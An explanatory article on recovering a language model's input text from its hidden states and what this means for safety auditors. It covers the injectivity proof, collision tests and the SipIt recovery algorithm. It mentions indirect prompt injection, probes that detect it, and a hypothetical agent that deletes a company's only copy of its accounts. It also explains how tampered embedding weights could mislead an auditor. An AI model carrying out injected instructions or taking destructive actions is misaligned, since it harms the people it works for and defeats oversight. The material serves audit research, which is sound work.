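# Reconstructing a language model's input from its hidden states: help or hindrance to safety oversight

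## What hidden states are and what an auditor wants from them

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots and coding agents run on such models. To produce its estimate, the model computes many intermediate results, each a long list of numbers. Researchers call these lists hidden states, or sometimes activations.

For the type of model behind most current chatbots, a program that has the hidden states and the model that produced them can often recover the exact input, word for word. These hidden states are therefore not a safe substitute for the text, although they look like noise to a human reader and engineers have often treated them as safe. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, list several kinds of system that rely on this assumption, keeping the raw text inside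 a trusted perimeter and sending only the hidden states outside it.

That is plainly a privacy problem, but it may also be useful to people who check AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define AI audits in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* as structured evaluations that aim to identify risks and improve transparency. Hidden states can be part of an auditor's evidence, and their value depends on how the model produces them.

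### One prompt through the model

Somebody might type the prompt "Delete the old backups" to an AI agent with access to a company's servers. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard steps.

A program called the tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Suppose it produces four here, one per word. Each token has an ID number, its place in the model's fixed vocabulary. Llama-3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta whose weights anyone can download, has a vocabulary of more than 120,000 entries. The model uses each ID to look up a row in a table. This row is the token's embedding, which in Llama-3 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. The lookup doesn't depend on context, so "old" gets the same row in a sentence about backups as in one about cheese.

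The four rows of numbers then pass through the model's 32 layers. Each layer turns them into four new rows of the same length in two steps. In the attention step, each position draws in information from other positions, so the row for "backups" can reflect the "old" in front of it. A small neural network then transforms each position separately. The layer adds the results of both steps to the rows it received. The row for one token after one layer is the hidden state of that token at that layer.

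A four-token sentence has 128 hidden states in a 32-layer model, or 524,288 numbers. A full record consists of the hidden states for every position at a single layer, which is 16,384 numbers. At the usual two bytes per number, that record takes up about 32 kilobytes for a sentence of 22 characters.

The prediction itself depends directly on just one of the 128, the hidden state of the last token at the last layer. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, writes the final step as a formula:

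p(next token) = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here h is that last hidden state and "norm" rescales it. W is a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, so the multiplication gives one score for each token that could come next. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The program picks a token, perhaps "from", appends it to the text, and repeats the computation.

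In these models, attention lets each position draw on itself and on earlier positions, but never on later ones. Engineers call models with this design decoder-only. The model is trained to predict every next token in a text at once, and if the position of "old" could draw on the position of "backups", the model could copy the token it is meant to predict. The restriction applies at every layer. The first-layer hidden state of "old" depends on the embeddings of "Delete", "the" and "old", its second-layer hidden state depends on the first-layer hidden states of those three tokens, and so on. Replacing "backups" with "photos" therefore leaves the hidden states of the first three tokens unchanged at all 32 layers, apart from rounding.

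The hidden state of "the" therefore cannot contain anything about "backups", and only the last position can reflect the whole prompt. In a full record, each position adds exactly one unknown token to the ones before it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) use this in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* to recover a prompt one token at a time.

Because later text never alters earlier hidden states, a model adding its five-hundredth word does not need to recompute the hidden states for the first 499. From each token's hidden state, every attention step computes two more lists: a key, which determines how much later positions draw from that token, and a value, which is what they draw. The server keeps these lists in memory, in what engineers call the key-value cache, or KV cache.

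### Where hidden states leave the machine

In the simplest arrangement one machine does all of this and discards the numbers afterwards. Larger deployments are often less tidy.

In some systems, a phone or laptop runs a model's early layers and sends the resulting hidden states to a server, which runs the rest, so that the text itself never leaves the device. Other systems spread a model that is too big for one machine across several. Dong and colleagues give the example of PETAL, in which a group of servers jointly runs models of up to 405 billion parameters. Each server must know the full weights to choose which layers to run. A participating server may therefore hold both a stranger's hidden states and the weights it would need to turn them back into text.

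Others keep caches between requests, because many requests to a commercial model begin with the same long block of instructions and processing it once saves money. OpenAI says in its developer documentation that its prompt cache stores key-value tensors (blocks of numbers) "rather than the original prompt text", may hold them in encrypted form on the machine that computed them, and keeps them for at most 24 hours. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page gives a default lifetime of five minutes, with an hour available at extra cost. Keys and values are not quite hidden states, since the model computes them from hidden states, and Bell measured only hidden states at a single layer. He still describes any cached or logged activation as "a functionally lossless record of the user's input". If he is right, storing tensors is closer to storing text than it sounds.

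Some hidden states go to people who want to inspect them. Dong and colleagues cite studies in which the hidden states of deep layers helped detect factual errors, jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its safety rules) and backdoors (behaviours planted in training and set off by a trigger). A developer could therefore give hidden states to an outside safety auditor. Dong and colleagues raise this possibility mainly to cast the auditor as the attacker, who follows the rules but secretly keeps the hidden states to reconstruct the inputs later.

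### What an auditor gets to see

Casper and colleagues take their terms for levels of access from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and study the outputs. With white-box access, an auditor can inspect everything inside the model, including its weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune it (train it further). Grey-box access is anything in between.

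Auditors have good reasons to want more than a model's outputs. A language model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so a black-box result depends heavily on which queries the tester thought to try. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

Papers disagree about where hidden states belong in this scheme. Casper and colleagues classify access to only some inner activations as grey-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts "some activation patterns" under grey-box and full activations under white-box, along with the weights. Dong and colleagues, who come from computer security, use "black-box" for an attacker who sees the hidden states but not the weights. The same auditor could therefore fall under any of the three labels, depending on the paper.

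The weights matter most for recovering text. An auditor who has them can run any candidate text through the model and compare the resulting hidden states with the recorded ones. The auditor can also compute gradients, which show how to change the candidate so that its hidden states move closer to the recorded ones. The auditor can do this without a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe a "de facto white-box" arrangement in which the auditor can run any computation on the developer's system but cannot take the weights away.

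Few outside auditors have a record of a model's hidden states. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that developers often restrict external evaluators to black-box access, and that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls grey- and white-box access "currently highly limited" and notes that all access remains at the developer's discretion. For now, then, an auditor who has such a record is probably an employee of the company that built the model.

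### Two questions to put to a record

Suppose the agent in the example has deleted the only copy of a company's accounts, and an auditor obtains the hidden states from that session. The auditor has two separate questions: what text did the model receive, and what did it do with that text?

The question about the input has a definite answer, a string of tokens. The user may have typed the instruction, or it may have been in a web page that the agent opened, an attack that security researchers call indirect prompt injection. An auditor who has the exact input can tell which happened.

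The question about processing is harder even to pose. An auditor might ask whether anything in the model's computation distinguished a last remaining copy from a spare one, or whether the model represented the instruction as coming from a stranger and carried it out anyway. An exact transcript of the input does not settle either question. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) build auditing tests of this type in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. The tasks are to bring out a model's latent knowledge, find out whether a hint misled it, and catch it in a silent fabrication.

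Auditors have two main tools for reading hidden states. The simpler is the probe, a small classifier that looks for one property. The auditor collects hidden states from many texts, some with an injected instruction and some without, trains the classifier to tell them apart, and applies it to new cases. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses a probe this way. According to the paper, a probe that predicts well indicates that the hidden states contain features predictive of exposure, but not what those features represent. Exposure means only that the input contained an injected instruction, so even a probe that detects it perfectly doesn't show whether the model obeyed.

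A more ambitious method is the verbalizer, a language model that describes the hidden states of another model, the target, in words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) explains the common versions. The researcher inserts the target's hidden states into the verbalizer's layers, together with a question such as "What is the name of the city?", and the verbalizer writes an answer. Some methods insert only the last token's hidden state, while others insert a full record of the hidden states. A newer design, the natural language autoencoder, pairs the verbalizer with a second model that rebuilds the hidden state from the description. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that such descriptions are readable and informative but also contain false claims about the target's input, at a rate that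 does not fall with training.

Whichever tool an auditor uses, the auditor wants what Li and colleagues call privileged information, which means facts about a model that one can get from its internal states but not by prompting it. In their example, a text mentions a person called Alice, and a verbalizer uses the target model's hidden states to name the country Alice comes from. The target may have known the country and encoded it in its hidden states. But the verbalizer may have only picked up the name "Alice" from the hidden states and supplied the country from its own memory. The auditor sees the same answer in both cases, but in the second case it shows only that the target had been given the name.

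### Good news for auditors, or only a leak

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from how completely hidden states can preserve text. Nikolaou and colleagues, who prove under stated conditions that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states, see this as a sound basis for audits. If hidden states preserve everything about the input, an auditor whose probe fails to find a feature of the prompt knows that the probe is at fault. They call this "a clean baseline for interpretability and auditing". It would also mean that a record of the hidden states, unlike a summary, could not omit a sentence of the prompt.

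The less hopeful reading starts from the same theorem and comes partly from the same researchers. Nikolaou and colleagues also call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that whoever stores them should have the same data-protection duties as someone who stores the prompts. Słowikowski and Majewski conclude from their own experiments that the last-layer hidden states of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, are as sensitive as the original text. On this view, an auditor who receives hidden states has received the user's conversation and perhaps little else. Li and colleagues doubt that a description covering only the input helps a researcher understand a model, because the researcher already has the input.

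That objection is strong in a laboratory, where the researcher wrote the prompt. It is weaker for an auditor who arrives after the accounts are gone, with a record of hidden states and a text log that the developer could have edited. This auditor has no copy of the input that they have reason to trust, so recovering it would be valuable. The recovered text would still not establish whether the model believed those accounts were a spare copy.

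## Whether a recorded hidden state identifies a single input

A hidden state can replace a missing log only if just one input could have produced it. If "Delete the old backups" and "Copy the old backups" produced the same hidden state, an auditor could not tell from it which instruction the agent had received, however good the reconstruction method.

There are reasons to expect that different inputs can produce the same hidden state. Before each step, a layer rescales its list of numbers by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread, so (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) come out practically the same. Attention takes weighted averages, and different lists can have the same average. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that these standard parts of a transformer (a model built from attention layers) are many-to-one. If the input could be any list of numbers,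 it could not in general be recovered.

A model's actual input is far more restricted. It is a sequence of rows from the embedding table, up to a maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. In a room lit by a lamp, countless points cast their shadows onto the same spot on the wall. But if someone hangs a thousand tiny beads in the room and places the lamp at random, two beads share a shadow only if they happen to line up exactly with the lamp. The proof that Nikolaou and colleagues released in October 2025 and published at ICLR in 2026 rests on the same principle, with prompts in place of the beads and the model's weights in place of the lamp's position.

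### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns a decoder-only model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. The developer draws the starting weights at random from a distribution with a density, such as a bell curve, and trains the model by gradient descent for any finite number of steps, with every step size between 0 and 1. With probability one, the trained model then satisfies

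s ≠ s′ ⇒ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts s and s′ within the length limit. Here θ stands for the trained weights, and r(s; θ) is the hidden state of the last token at the last layer. The probability refers to the random draw of the starting weights. Bad draws exist, but their total probability is zero.

Proving that the hidden state at the last position identifies the prompt is harder than proving that the full set of hidden states does. The model computes its final hidden state from the full set at any earlier layer, so two prompts that differ in that one state must also differ in the full set. Nikolaou and colleagues credit Sutter and co-authors with an earlier proof that the full set is almost surely unique to each prompt in an untrained model. The theorem that Nikolaou and colleagues prove requires only the last position's state, and it holds after training.

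The proof starts by fixing two prompts and letting the weights vary. Define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

which is the squared distance between the two hidden states. A collision means h(θ) = 0. This function is real-analytic: near any point it equals a power series, a kind of polynomial with infinitely many terms. Matrix multiplication is a polynomial already, softmax divides exponentials by a positive total, and the rescaling step has a small positive constant under its square root, so it never divides by zero. Adding, multiplying and chaining such functions gives another real-analytic function.

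If a real-analytic function equals zero throughout a region, however small, it equals zero everywhere. By a stronger version of this fact, h is either zero for every possible setting of the weights or zero only on a set of settings with measure zero. Such a set has no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area.

To show that h is not zero everywhere, it is enough to find one model, even a useless one, that gives the two prompts different last hidden states. If the prompts end in different tokens or have different lengths, one can switch off all the layers. The last hidden state is then just the token's embedding plus a vector for its position, and one can choose these to differ. "Delete the old backups" and "Delete the new backups" end in the same token, so they need a different method. One can set a single attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention step) so that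 the position of "backups" attends almost entirely to the third position and copies the information there, which differs between the two prompts.

A random draw from a distribution with a density has probability zero of landing in a set of zero volume. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and finitely many sets of zero volume together have zero volume, so with probability one a single draw gives the two prompts in every pair different hidden states.

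Training could still spoil this by pulling the weights into the collision set. A step of gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss, ∇L its gradient and η the step size. The danger is a step that flattens a whole region of weights onto a set without volume. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a step stretches or shrinks volume around each point, and flattening requires it to be zero. It is itself a real-analytic function of the weights, so again one example settles the matter. With all weights at zero, the determinant equals

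(1 − η²‖w‖²)^d

where d is the length of a hidden state and w is the difference between a uniform guess over the vocabulary and the correct answer. The length of w is always below one, so any step size below one keeps the determinant positive. A step can therefore bend and stretch the space of weights, but it flattens it only on a set of zero volume, and the same holds after any finite number of steps. Only a set of starting weights with zero volume can lead gradient descent to a collision.

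The theorem establishes that only one prompt fits a given hidden state, which does not guarantee that the prompt can be found. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the result to the model's output probabilities, which in theory also identify the system prompt, the standing instructions the model received. In the experiments, a model instructed to love a certain animal produced 10,000 sequences of numbers, and a search program tried to reconstruct the instruction from them. In 18 of 20 runs, the program found a prompt that named the right animal but was worded differently from the original.

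### Where real models depart from the assumptions

The proof requires a real-analytic activation function, which the small neural network in each layer applies to its numbers. ReLU, an older and once very common choice, is not real-analytic because it is zero for every negative number and then rises in a straight line. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 models, including Llama-3, Gemma-2, Qwen-3 and DeepSeek-V3, and all of them use real-analytic activation functions.

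That check covers only the curve. Several models on the list, such as Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks. A tiny change in the weights can switch a token from one network to another, which makes the hidden state jump, and the function is not analytic at the jump. Treating each routing pattern separately might repair the proof, but the published proof does not do this.

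The optimiser is a larger gap in the proof, which covers only plain gradient descent on single examples, batches or the full dataset. Developers usually train large models with Adam or a variant of it, which keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to scale each weight's step. The theorem doesn't cover Adam, momentum or weight decay. It also assumes the standard next-token loss, whereas the reinforcement learning that turns a raw model into an assistant optimises other quantities. These gaps don't make collisions likely, because a training method could create them only by flattening a region of weights onto the collision set, and there is no obvious reason why Adam would do that. But for most deployed models, the theorem only makes it plausible that each hidden state identifies a single input.

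The proof's assumption about position is the only one whose failure makes different prompts produce the same hidden state. The model in the proof adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, as GPT-2 does. The proof relies on this to separate prompts that differ in length but end in the same token. Most current open models instead use rotary encodings, which change how strongly positions attend to one another. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that rotary encodings change the weights in attention's average but not the vectors being averaged.

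In a rotary model with no start-of-text marker, the prompts "no" and "no no" produce the same last hidden state in exact arithmetic. Every position starts from the same embedding, and attention averages identical lists of numbers, which gives the same list back whatever the attention weights. The positions therefore stay identical through every layer, and the last hidden state is the same for one "no" as for fifty, even if the model's weights are chosen at random. Most rotary models avoid this in practice because a start-of-text marker precedes the prompt. The marker adds a different list to the average, in an amount that can depend on the prompt's length. A full record avoids the problem even without the marker, because it contains one hidden state per token and the auditor can count them.

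Somebody who controls the weights can also build collisions on purpose. Nikolaou and colleagues describe the simplest way, which is to give two vocabulary entries the same embedding, so that swapping one token for the other changes no hidden state. Another way is to make two position vectors equal and tune the remaining weights to suppress other signals of position. They set these cases aside because random initialisation and ordinary training would never produce them. An auditor who suspects the developer cannot dismiss them as easily, because a theorem about random draws does not cover weights that somebody edited by hand. With white-box access, though, the auditor can search the embedding table for duplicate rows in seconds.

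A more basic problem is that the theorem allows exceptions on a set of measure zero. Computers store weights with a limited number of digits, so the possible settings form a finite set, which has measure zero. Strictly speaking, then, the theorem guarantees nothing about any model that has run on a computer. It gives a strong reason to expect that collisions are rare, but further evidence has to come from measurements.

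### What the collision tests found

Nikolaou and colleagues collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large text collections and Python code on GitHub. For each model, they compared the last token's hidden state across all pairs of prompts, about 5 billion comparisons. They marked a collision threshold at a distance of 10⁻⁶ in their plots, but in the code they counted a collision when every number in one hidden state matched its counterpart in the other within a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁵ and an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁸. They found no collisions at any layer they examined in GPT-2, Gemma-3, Llama-3.1, Mistral, Phi-4-mini or a 33-million-parameter model called TinyStories.

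They also repeated the test on quantized models, whose weights they had rounded to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. These are the smallest distances between any two prompts at the final layer:

| Model | Full precision, from the table of distances by layer | Full precision, from the table on quantized models | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.620 | 1.274 | 6.597 | 2.281 |
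| Mistral-7B | 1.274 | 1.136 | 2.692 | 1.748 |
| Phi-4-mini | 9.020 | 8.780 | 20.956 | 18.368 |

The two full-precision columns describe the same models at the same layer, so they should match, but they don't, and the paper does not explain why. The larger figure for Llama has some support, because the appendix prints one of the closest pairs and gives its distance as 1.274. Either figure is at least 600,000 times the threshold, so there are no collisions whichever is right. The discrepancy does affect the paper's claim that quantization "more than doubles" the minimum distance. In the paper's table on quantized models, this is true at 8 bits, but at 4 bits the distance grows by a factor of about 1.8 for Llama and 1.5 for Mistral.

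Most of those 5 billion comparisons were easy, because two documents picked at random from the internet have little in common. In a harder test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting hidden states. Again they found no collisions in either GPT-2 Small or Gemma-3 1B. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model. That figure fits Gemma, whose vocabulary of roughly 262,000 tokens gives about 34 billion pairs for each of the ten prompts, but GPT-2 has only 50,257 tokens, so the same procedure would give it about 13 billion pairs in total.

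For an auditor with only the last hidden state, the most informative experiment is a smaller one in the appendix. The model uses this state to predict the next token, but the experiment found that it also retains information about the earlier text that the prediction doesn't need. Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 different 50-token passages from Wikipedia and ended each with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", so the next word was always "dog". The final-layer states all differed, and the smallest distance between any two was 3.494 for Mistral and 6.227 for Llama.

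The tests of prompt length, in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-3 1B, used prompts of up to about 500 tokens. The minimum distance rose quickly over the first few dozen tokens and then levelled off. An agent's session can run to tens of thousands of tokens, where a different limit applies.

### How much one hidden state can hold

A Llama-3 8B hidden state consists of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 65,536 bits, so there are at most 2^65,536 possible hidden states. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes log₂(128,000) ≈ 16.97 bits. From a length of about 3,863 tokens (65,536 divided by 16.97), there are more possible token sequences than hidden states, so at least two sequences must share a hidden state, regardless of the model's weights or how it was trained.

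The limit depends on the precision of the stored numbers. It rises to about 7,700 tokens at 32 bits per number and falls to about 970 at 4 bits. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which treats hidden states as lists of real numbers. A real number can have infinitely many digits, so it could encode a text of any length.

Most of those sequences are gibberish, and ordinary text needs far less room. After "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", the word "dog" carries almost no information. If English prose takes three bits per token on average, which is roughly what a good language model achieves, then 65,536 bits would be enough for about 22,000 tokens with perfect compression. We should not expect a model's hidden states to come close to that, because training optimizes them to predict the next token, not to compress the past. Some of the text an auditor cares about is also hard to compress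 and needs nearly the full 17 bits per token, such as passwords, account numbers, encryption keys, or instructions that an attacker has encoded to get them past a filter.

The limit does not apply to a full record, because its capacity grows with the text. Each new position adds 65,536 bits but only one unknown token, which takes about 17 bits to identify. That token can be identified if the 128,000 candidates for its position produce different hidden states, a much weaker condition than requiring every possible document to do so. The exhaustive test on Gemma checked this condition for ten prompts, and it held.

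### Repetition at low precision

The counting argument proves that collisions exist but doesn't locate any. The closest natural pairs may show where to look. For both Llama and Mistral, Nikolaou and colleagues found that these pairs were near-identical pieces of Python code, typically the same snippet with and without a few extra line breaks at the end.

Repeated tokens are hard to count by averaging. Suppose an attention head spreads its attention evenly over a start marker and a run of line breaks. The marker's share is 1/1,001 after 1,000 line breaks and 1/1,002 after 1,001, a difference of about one millionth. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, neighbouring values in this range are nearly eight times that far apart, and both shares round to the same number.

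Guo and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. They study models that have no positional information, or that have only a bias on attention which stops changing beyond some distance. Attention adds up many terms, and in their setting the computer rounds the total after each addition. Adding the same small number again and again eventually has no effect. In bfloat16, for instance, a running total of ones sticks at 256, because 257 rounds back down. Once that has happened in every layer, further copies of the token leave the hidden state and the prediction exactly as they were. For a model with D layers and p-bit arithmetic, this is certain to have happened after

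κ = Σ (n_ℓ + 2^p)

copies, where the sum runs over the D layers and n_ℓ is the distance at which the bias in layer ℓ stops changing. Making the hidden states longer does not help. That sets this result apart from the counting limit, which recedes as the list of numbers grows.

The proof's practical relevance is harder to judge. The collision is certain by κ tokens, but it may occur much sooner. For 32 layers, 16-bit arithmetic and no bias, κ is about 2.1 million, which is longer than most sessions. At 8 bits it is 8,192. But the proof assumes strict left-to-right addition with rounding at every step, while many real systems add in blocks and keep the running total at 32 bits. It also doesn't cover rotary models. Guo and colleagues found that rotary models they had trained failed to copy long runs of one character, and that leading commercial models often produced too many characters or stopped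 early. These failures are consistent with the models failing to track the length of a run, but they don't prove a collision, since a model's hidden state may contain the count even if the model fails to use it.

An auditor will seldom care whether a prompt contained 1,000 line breaks or 1,001, but long padding can obscure an instruction placed before it. If attention is spread evenly, each earlier token's share shrinks as the padding grows. Trained attention can focus on the instruction and keep it detectable, but an auditor can't be sure from the last hidden state that it did.

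The quantized models in the tests above had rounded weights, but their hidden states were not rounded to 4 bits. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025), a follow-up to the theorem, tests rounding the stored hidden states and reports a modest number of collisions at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. It attributes them to the rounding itself.

Storing hidden states at 16 bits distinguishes inputs better, though not perfectly. The smallest gap between two hidden states in Llama's first layer was 0.001, or about 0.000016 per number if spread evenly over 4,096 numbers. If a typical entry is around 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart. Roughly a quarter of the entries would then round differently, so the two stored records would differ in about a thousand places. An auditor who can reproduce the original computation bit for bit could still tell them apart,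 but for one whose hardware rounds slightly differently, a gap this small is hard to tell from noise.

### What to establish about a record

Whether a record identifies a single input depends most on which token positions it covers. If it covers all of them, the auditor needs each token to be distinguishable given the ones before it, and both the theory and the tests give good reason to believe it is. If it contains only the last hidden state, there is good evidence that the state is unique to its prompt for prompts of a few hundred tokens, but this can't be guaranteed for arbitrary prompts longer than a few thousand. A record that begins partway through a session falls between these cases. Every hidden state in it depends on the missing opening, which the auditor would have to know from another source or reconstruct too.

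The auditor also has to know the precision at which the model ran and the precision at which its hidden states were saved. A developer may compute at 16 bits and store at 4 to save disk space, which permanently discards the finer digits. Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery method tolerates errors only up to half the distance between the two closest candidates, and the rounding error from coarse storage uses up that tolerance.

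The best layer to store is less clear. In the table of distances by layer, Llama's smallest distance between prompts grows from 0.001 at the first layer to 0.620 at the last, which seems to favour deep layers, but the collisions at 4 bits were concentrated there. Both can be true because each layer adds to the numbers it receives, so the numbers tend to grow with depth, and a coarse format that covers a wider range leaves bigger gaps between its values. Whether a record can distinguish two prompts depends on the distance between them relative to the rounding error at that layer, which an auditor with the weights can measure before relying on the record.

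Finally, the record identifies an input only in combination with one exact model, because the theorem compares prompts run through the same weights. Suppose a developer takes the model that received "Delete the old backups" and swaps the rows for "old" and "new" in its embedding table. In the altered model, "Delete the new backups" produces the same hidden states at every position and layer. An auditor given the altered weights and the genuine record will recover the wrong instruction, and running that instruction through the altered weights will reproduce the record exactly. Swapping the two words' ID numbers in the tokenizer has the same effect. The auditor therefore needs evidence of which weights and tokenizer were in use at the time, such as a cryptographic fingerprint of both files that the developer handed over before the incident.

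## Recovering the input text from recorded hidden states

An auditor with the right weights, the matching tokenizer and a full record of hidden states still has to convert those numbers into text. The crudest method is to run every possible prompt through the model until one reproduces the record. For a four-token prompt and Llama-3's vocabulary of about 128,000 entries, that means trying up to 2.7 × 10²⁰ prompts. A full record allows a much shorter search because attention never uses later positions, so the auditor can identify the first token before knowing anything about the second.

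### One token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues built this search into an algorithm called SipIt. Take a toy model whose vocabulary consists of "delete", "keep" and "backups", and whose hidden states have just two numbers each. Suppose the record of a two-word prompt is (0.9, 0.2) at the first position and (0.4, 0.7) at the second. With made-up numbers, the search could go like this:

| Text the auditor runs | Hidden state at its last position | Recorded hidden state | Match |
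|---|---|---|---|
| keep | (0.1, 0.8) | (0.9, 0.2) | no |
| backups | (0.5, −0.3) | (0.9, 0.2) | no |
| delete | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.2) | yes |
| delete delete | (0.8, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.7) | no |
| delete keep | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.7) | no |
| delete backups | (0.4, 0.7) | (0.4, 0.7) | yes |

Once "delete" reproduces the first recorded state, the auditor keeps it and tries each word in the second position. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of |V| entries, SipIt needs at most T × |V| trials, or six in this example. A four-token prompt for Llama-3 needs at most 512,000 trials. Under the assumptions of the uniqueness theorem, SipIt recovers the true prompt with probability one.

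A real record may differ slightly from what the auditor's machine computes, because of rounding or deliberate noise. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SipIt still succeeds if, at every position t,

‖e_t‖ < Δ_t / 2

where e_t is the error in the recorded hidden state and Δ_t is the smallest distance between the hidden states of any two candidate tokens after the same prefix. The reason is simple geometry. If the record lies within Δ_t/2 of the true token's state, and every other candidate lies at least Δ_t from that state, then every other candidate is more than Δ_t/2 from the record. At the first position of the toy example, the two closest candidates are "delete" and "backups", 0.64 apart, so the search tolerates an error of up to 0.32. An auditor with the weights can measure this gap at any position by running the whole vocabulary once. The condition has to hold everywhere, because one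 wrong token gives every later trial the wrong prefix.

Testing 128,000 candidates per token would be slow, so SipIt uses gradients to order them. It starts with an arbitrary vector in the unknown token's place and computes which small change would bring the hidden state closer to the recorded one. After each change, it finds the vocabulary entry nearest to the vector and tests it. If that token doesn't match, SipIt rules it out and continues. The gradients affect only the order of the search, so a bad guess slows the search but doesn't make the result less accurate.

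Nikolaou and colleagues tested SipIt on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, of which 90 were meaningful sentences and 10 were random strings of tokens. SipIt recovered every token, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt (standard deviation 36 seconds) on a single A100 graphics processor. The same search in random order took about 3,890 seconds. HardPrompts, an older method that uses gradients to find prompts with a desired effect, ran for more than 6,000 seconds and recovered none of the prompts.

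SipIt also recovered 50 ten-token prompts without error from two larger models with weights rounded to 4 bits. Each prompt took 112 seconds for Mistral-7B and 549 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B. SipIt tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token, or roughly 60 candidates for Mistral and 270 for Llama. Nikolaou and colleagues present this as evidence of robustness to noise. However, if the same 4-bit weights produced both the recorded hidden states and the candidates' hidden states, both contain the same rounding errors and there is little noise to overcome. Recording hidden states at full precision and inverting them with 4-bit weights would be a harder test.

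An agent's session is much longer than ten tokens. At 55 seconds per token, a 4,000-token prompt would take about 61 hours on Llama-3.1-8B, and at 11 seconds per token it would take about 12 hours on Mistral-7B. These extrapolations could be too low, because each trial takes more computation as the prefix grows, or too high, because an auditor can cache the prefix and test many candidates at once on several machines. The longest prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues timed had 200 tokens, on GPT-2 Small, where recovery time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last.

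An auditor can also order the search by the model's own predictions, trying the likeliest tokens first. After "Delete the old", a language model will rank "backups" far above most of its vocabulary, so the search will usually finish early. *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly perfect recovery from hidden states across several models with open weights. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, this method ranks candidates with a language model, but scores the whole vocabulary before choosing a token and has no formal guarantee of exactness.

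Trying the most likely tokens first works better for ordinary prose than for passwords or encoded instructions, whose tokens the model doesn't expect. If the search stops early, it can miss such tokens entirely. In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) searched only the most likely eighth of the vocabulary in a test on Llama-3.2-1B. This cut the average time per layer from 5.06 to 2.17 seconds and kept 96.1% of the reconstruction quality. An auditor looking for an attacker's unusual text should search the remaining seven eighths before giving up on a token.

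### Checking a reconstruction by replay

An auditor can check a complete reconstruction by replay, which means running it through the model and comparing the resulting hidden states with the recorded ones. This doesn't require the original text.

Słowikowski and Majewski (July 2026) show how well the check works by using a recovery method that makes mistakes. Like SipIt, the method works from left to right and uses gradients to adjust a vector in the unknown token's place, but it tests real tokens only after the adjustment is finished. It then runs the vocabulary entries nearest to the vector one by one, up to a set number called the candidate window, and commits to the first that reproduces the recorded state within a tolerance. If none does, it commits to the nearest entry.

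They then added up the squared errors from replay across the positions of each ten-token prompt. For correctly recovered prompts, the total stayed around 10⁻¹¹ throughout. For the others, it jumped at the first wrong token and kept rising, because every later hidden state depended on the mistake. By the last position, the totals for the two groups differed by about ten orders of magnitude. The jump also shows where the error is, so the auditor can return to that position and search more widely.

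Słowikowski and Majewski recovered 66.9% of 450 prompts exactly with their baseline setting and 97.5% of 200 prompts with their most thorough setting, all on GPT-2 Small. They credit the improvement to a wider candidate window, which grew from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, but the thorough setting also doubled the number of gradient steps. In a separate test with the window fixed at 2,000 tokens, doubling the steps raised the exact-match rate to about 84%, so the extra steps may explain around half of the gain.

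SipIt beat both settings. On 100 prompts shared by all the methods, it recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while the thorough setting recovered 96 at 30.6 seconds per token. Słowikowski and Majewski argue that SipIt's faster design loses the error signal. That is true of the measurements they take during the search, but an auditor can replay any finished text through the model, whichever method produced it.

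The failures mostly involved very common words. Of the 542 wrong tokens, 417 began with a space, as GPT-2 tokens do at the start of a word. The most frequent were "the", the comma, "and" and "of". The embeddings of such tokens are close together, so a slightly misplaced vector ends up nearer to the wrong one. Names, technical terms and digits have embeddings that are further apart, and they were rarely wrong.

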